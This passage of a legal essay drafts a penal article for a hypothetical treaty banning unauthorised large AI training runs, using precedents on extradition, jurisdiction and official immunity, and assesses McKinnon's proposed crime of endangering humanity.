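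| Terrorist Financing Convention | Providing or collecting funds for terrorism | Collecting the money | Intent or knowledge | People and companies | Territory, nationals abroad, and any suspect found there | Listing by the Financial Action Task Force |
| French cloning law | Trying to bring about the birth of a clone | Joining a group that prepares it | Intent | Anyone | France, and nationals abroad | No treaty requires the law |
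| US export controls | Unlicensed exports and some kinds of help | Attempt or conspiracy | Wilfulness for prison, none for civil fines | People and companies | Wherever the goods go; some work by Americans anywhere | Trade pressure on other governments |
| EU AI Act | Selling models without the required safeguards | Sale | Negligence is enough for model providers | Mainly companies | Any provider that sells in the EU | The Commission can sue a member state |

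Governments accept duties to legislate more readily than they carry them out. By July 2025, according to the OPCW, 192 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had designated a national authority, which takes little more than naming an office, but far fewer had passed complete laws.

Most members of the convention claim jurisdiction over crimes their nationals commit abroad, but hardly any known convictions rest on it. Drafters should therefore expect most trials to take place where the suspect, the company or the chips are.

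Proving that someone lacked a licence is easier than proving their purpose. European courts gave Khan's suppliers light sentences for breaking export rules, but a licensing offence can carry a heavy penalty, as in American export law, where the maximum is twenty years. Offences that cover early preparation need precise wording, because German and French judges narrowed the vague ones.

States seem to respond more to losing money or supplies than to reminders. The comparison is rough, since the Financial Action Task Force deals with finance ministries and the OPCW often deals with small offices that have little influence over parliament. Still, no regime that relies on reminders has come close to full compliance.

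### A penal article

A superintelligence treaty could combine the most useful parts of these precedents. Such an article might read as follows, with the origin of each clause after it:

1. *Each Party shall make it a crime to carry out a training run of more than 10^22 operations without written authorisation under this treaty, or to continue a run after the technical body has ordered it to stop.* The number, the authorisation and the stop order come from the MIRI draft.
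2. *The offender must know that the run lacks an authorisation it needs, or recklessly disregard that risk. The purpose of the run is irrelevant.* Recklessness is the standard in the Sanders bill, and export law already disregards the buyer's purpose.
3. *Each Party shall make it a crime to agree to carry out such a run or, if its law does not punish agreements, to take an active part in a group that plans one. It shall also be a crime to obtain chips, fit out premises, or provide money or computing time, knowing that they are for such a run.* The Palermo Convention supplies the choice between agreement and group, here without its condition of material gain. The British chemical weapons statute supplies the premises, and the Financing Convention the money. The clause uses "obtain" and not "seek" because of the French ruling on preparation.
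4. *Anyone who supplies more than a set amount of computing power shall first check the customer's authorisation, and commits an offence by failing to do so.* The American rule on remote access to chips similarly makes data centres find out who their customers are.
5. *Companies are liable as well as people. For offences under paragraphs 1 and 3, the maximum sentence shall be at least four years in prison, and fines on companies shall be in proportion to turnover.* Four years is the Palermo Convention's test of a serious crime. The EU AI Act sets fines by turnover.
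6. *Each Party shall apply these offences to acts wholly or partly on its territory, including the remote use of chips there, and to acts anywhere by its nationals, habitual residents and companies, even if the acts are lawful where they take place.* The Chemical Weapons Convention covers territory and nationals. French cloning law adds residents, and the British statute adds companies.
7. *A Party that finds a suspect on its territory shall extradite her or submit the case to its own prosecutors, without exception whatsoever, and shall give its courts the jurisdiction they need. Neither a pardon before trial nor official position releases it from this duty.* This is the Hague formula from the hijacking and terrorism conventions. The last sentence responds to Khan's pardon and borrows from the Harvard Sussex draft.
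8. *Parties with jurisdiction shall consult within fourteen days and choose one of them to lead. If they cannot agree, the state where the chips are shall lead. The others shall hand over their evidence within sixty days, and nobody shall stand trial twice for the same run.* The Palermo Convention requires consultation but sets no deadline and no order of priority. NATO's 1951 agreement on troops stationed abroad shows that states can rank their claims in advance.
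9. *A Party that has not passed these laws within a year shall lose its presumed right to buy AI chips.* In the MIRI draft, sales of chips between members have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. This clause would treat a member without a law as an outsider.

The last clause would have little effect on states without large data centres, because they could easily do without the chips. If an engineer worked from such a state, prosecutors would depend on the law of the state where the chips were located.

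### The example project under the article

Suppose the company in A and the engineer in B carry out an unauthorised run that passes 10^24 operations at the data centre in C. All three states can prosecute, since part of the offence took place in each. A also has jurisdiction over the company as its own, and B over the engineer as its national and resident.

Each state can make arrests only on its own soil, so B would arrest the engineer, A would arrest the managers, and C would arrest the data-centre owner if he had not checked for an authorisation. The most useful step before any trial is for C to switch off the chips, which it can do.

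C would lead if the three states could not agree on who should. It would ask A and B to extradite the suspects, and either could refuse if it put the case to its own prosecutors. The managers might then stand trial in A and the engineer in B, with both courts using the same logs from C as evidence. The ban on second trials matters because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human-rights treaty on the subject, has been understood to prevent a second trial only in the same country. Without the clause, B could acquit the engineer and C could try her again if she changed planes there.

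Her best defence would be that the managers had shown her a forged authorisation. If she had no reason to doubt it, she would have acted neither knowingly nor recklessly, and only the managers would be guilty. If a colleague had told her that inspectors never visited the site, a court might decide that she had recklessly disregarded the risk.

### A limit that officials can change

The MIRI draft lets officials lower the training limits overnight, but the covenant forbids states to convict people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. It would be unfair to imprison a developer for starting a lawful training run on Monday if officials lowered the limit on Tuesday.

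Courts differ on how far officials may define crimes. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a penal clause in a law on beef labelling because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules were criminal. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), however, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent hazard. The Attorney General must give public notice at least thirty days before such a ban takes effect, whereas the MIRI draft requires no notice.

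Requiring authorisation for runs above 10^22 operations avoids most of the difficulty. If the technical body decided that runs of 5 × 10^23 had become dangerous, the inspectors could stop approving them the same day without changing the definition of the crime. The draft also lets the body pause a single run or a whole class of runs. Someone who ignored a stop order addressed to her could hardly claim she had no warning.

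Lowering the limit of 10^22 would change the definition of the crime, so the change should bind individuals only after publication and a notice period, perhaps of thirty days. According to the OPCW, some countries' laws provide that terms defined in treaties have the same meaning in domestic law. Such a provision could bring a new limit into force automatically, but a court might still ask whether the accused could have known of it.

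Scher and colleagues could object that thirty days is too long if a new method has made small runs dangerous, since the technical body would not know who was carrying them out. This gap is real, but waiting loses little deterrence because a penalty can't deter people who haven't heard of it. In the meantime, the police could have the power to stop a run and seize the chips without charging anyone.

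### Proving the size of a run

The penal article does not need the MIRI draft's presumption about a project's aim, because the aim is not part of the offence. The prosecutor must still prove that the accused trained a model, that the run used more than 10^22 operations, and that it was unauthorised.

Authorisation is the easiest of these to check, because the technical body would keep a register. Some legal systems would make the accused produce the permit. In *R v Edwards* (1975), the English Court of Appeal held that a man charged with selling alcohol without a licence had to prove that he had one. This burden is lighter than disproving a criminal aim, since a person with a permit can show it.

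The low limit also makes it easier to prove that a run was too large if the company has deleted its logs. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100 chips pass the limit of 10^22 operations in 17 minutes. If invoices show that the company used that many chips for two days, it would have passed the limit even at a hundredth of the assumed speed. Proving a run above 10^24 from the same invoices would be much harder, because the defence could argue that the chips were idle half the time.

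A better defence would be that the chips were running an existing model for customers, which the draft allows. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training moves much more data between chips than running a finished model does. Network records could therefore distinguish the two if C's law required data centres to keep them, though future training methods might narrow the difference.

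### States that never joined

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". State D has not joined the superintelligence treaty, so the treaty does not require it to ban anything, arrest anyone or answer a request for evidence.

Suppose the company re-registers in D and its managers move there, while the engineer stays in B and the chips in C. B and C can still prosecute, and C can still switch off the chips. A can prosecute any managers who are its nationals, and the others for anything they agreed before they left. But nobody can arrest the managers until they visit a member state.

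If the company takes its staff and chips to D as well, criminal law can do little beyond threatening the staff with arrest on a later trip. Members would have to rely on supply controls, which Article 34 allows because D has no right under the treaty to buy their chips. The MIRI draft would bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders without special permission. It would also require authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in most modern phones and laptops.

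The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a successful precedent for this kind of pressure. It required its members to restrict trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. But substitutes soon became available, and a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant might accept a few years without imports.

A member could also become a state like D by leaving. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Its criminal statute would remain in force until its parliament repealed it, which would probably not take long.

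Suppose instead that the engineer is a national of D. If she lives in B, little changes, because B can prosecute what she does on its territory. If she works from D on chips in C, C can prosecute her for what happened there, but it can arrest her only if she travels. D might protest that it never agreed to have its citizens tried under the treaty. The members could reply that the treaty imposes no duty on D, and that foreigners are subject to the law of a country where they commit a crime. The International Criminal Court relied on similar reasoning in 2023 when it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, although Russia is not a member. The alleged crime, the deportation of children, began in occupied territory of Ukraine, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

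The members' position would be weakest if she did everything in D and flew to B for a holiday. Clause 7 would still oblige B to act. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Yunis* (1991). Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, hijacked a Jordanian airliner with two Americans aboard. FBI agents lured him onto a yacht in the Mediterranean and arrested him, and an American court convicted him of hostage-taking although Lebanon had not joined the convention against it. His crime had American victims, whereas an engineer's training run might have harmed nobody. Non-member governments might also retaliate. In 2020 the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, which was investigating Americans for acts in Afghanistan, a member state. Drafters could reduce this risk by making clause 7 optional for acts that a non-member's citizens commit entirely at home, but the clause would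 then no longer deter those people from working on a banned project.

### When D's government runs the project

If D's government hires the engineer and runs the project in a state laboratory, members would also have to deal with the immunity of foreign officials. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited violence against Tutsis. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had violated his immunity merely by issuing and circulating the warrant. A serving foreign minister is immune from other countries' criminal courts even for alleged war crimes. He can still be tried in his own country, before some international courts, or abroad if his government waives the immunity or, in some cases, after he leaves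 office.

Heads of state and heads of government have the same personal immunity, which is why France's highest court annulled the warrant for Assad. B could not arrest D's president at a summit.

The director of D's laboratory would have only functional immunity, which covers what officials do on the state's behalf and continues after they leave office. On 15 May 2026 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles that remove this immunity for nine crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The Commission added the last three to an earlier list.

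Developing superintelligence is not on the International Law Commission's list of exceptions to state officials' immunity, and it would be hard to add. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), the Commission earlier left out terrorism and human trafficking, partly because it regarded them as transnational crimes rather than crimes under international law in the strict sense. A treaty offence of unauthorised training would probably fall into the same group. The article also argues that too few states have acted on even the existing exceptions for them to count as established law. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the list records existing law or proposes new law.

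A treaty can remove functional immunity between its own members. In 1999 the House of Lords held that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, could not rely on this immunity against torture charges, because Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the torture convention. Clause 7 makes official position irrelevant to the duty to prosecute, but an express waiver would be safer than leaving judges to infer one. The waiver would not affect officials of D, which has not waived their immunity.

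Under the Commission's articles, a state should normally notify the official's government before it starts proceedings (Fife 2026, *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, his statement as chairman of the committee that drafted the text). It may delay if a warning would endanger the investigation, but it must notify the government as soon as it has the official in custody. B could therefore keep its investigation of the laboratory director secret until it arrested him at the airport. D could then invoke his immunity or waive it.

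If A had asked B to extradite the director, B might also have had to consider his immunity. The committee discussed whether a state that receives an extradition request counts as the state exercising jurisdiction, but left the question for the commentary.

Invoking immunity could have a drawback for D. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France, that a state claiming immunity for its officials assumes responsibility for any wrongful act they committed on its behalf. Fife reports that the committee considered writing this into the articles but found the question unsettled. If D were a member of the treaty, claiming the director as its official would amount to admitting a violation. As a non-member, D would have broken no treaty, but the members would still learn from its claim who was running the project.

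### Aggression, and a crime of endangering humanity

International courts can try some leaders whom national courts cannot. The International Criminal Court recognises no immunity for heads of state, and its crime of aggression covers "planning, preparation, initiation or execution". Advocates of a ban might want a similar crime for presidents who order the development of superintelligence.

The existing crime of aggression would not fit, because it concerns one state's use of armed force against another, and a training run is not armed force. Unlike a preparatory offence, it punishes planning only if the attack takes place. It also applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action, which excludes most company executives. American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the industrialists of Krupp and IG Farben of planning aggressive war. Without a referral from the Security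 Council, the court cannot try nationals of non-members, such as the United States and China, for aggression.

The crime might more plausibly apply to enforcing a ban. A leader who ordered an air strike on a data centre in D would be using armed force against another state, and the MIRI draft's promise not to treat such strikes as aggression would not bind the court's judges.

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction, on her account, when a process is under way that would kill everyone if it continued. A person would commit the crime by starting or worsening such a process, even if it stopped in time. McKinnon compares this with drunk driving, where a prosecutor need not show that the particular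 driver was likely to kill anyone.

McKinnon bases the crime on harm to the security of living people and their descendants, rather than on the loss of the human species as such. This avoids difficult arguments about whether extinction would be bad in itself. It also keeps the crime close to existing ones, since international criminal law already protects basic rights. The philosopher Larry May holds that a crime against humanity must target its victims as members of a particular group. A danger to everybody would not meet that requirement. She answers that a widespread threat to basic rights should be enough, as Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman have argued.

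Her recklessness standard matters for AI because hardly any developer intends a catastrophe. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, along with a specialised convention against it. That crime would cover a terrorist with a pathogen, but probably nobody at an AI company. Recklessness requires only that the accused knew of an unacceptable danger and went ahead. Prosecutors could find evidence of that knowledge in public statements. Scher and colleagues quote the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI calling advanced AI a possible threat to civilisation or human existence. Executives could reply that they had taken precautions, or that someone less careful would otherwise have built the technology. They might also stop talking about the risks, which would leave the public less informed.

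A defendant would have a stronger argument about the danger itself. McKinnon adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's test, under which people should act against a massive loss, even without a precise probability, if, among other things, they understand well how it would come about. She counts AI among the dangers that have much less evidence or reliable theory behind them than climate change does. A court applying her test might therefore find that large training runs do not yet qualify. The comparison with drunk driving has a similar weakness, since lawmakers set alcohol limits from accident statistics, and nobody has statistics on superintelligence. A treaty limit avoids the problem because states can agree on a number as a precaution, without first proving that a run above it endangers humanity.

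The crime would also face institutional obstacles. McKinnon expects that mostly companies or states could commit it, but international courts try only individuals, and international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. In the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, a debate on making severe environmental destruction an international crime, one expert argues that adding a crime to the ICC's statute without wider changes would not reach the companies mainly responsible.

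McKinnon herself doubts whether governments should adopt the crime now, even if the moral argument succeeds. Doing so might weaken a fragile system of international courts, and powerful people might hide dangerous work more carefully to avoid prosecution. Secrecy would be especially harmful with AI, because other states would lose the chance to intervene before a training run finished. Inspectors who count chips could limit that harm, but adding a crime to the court's statute would not provide for inspectors.
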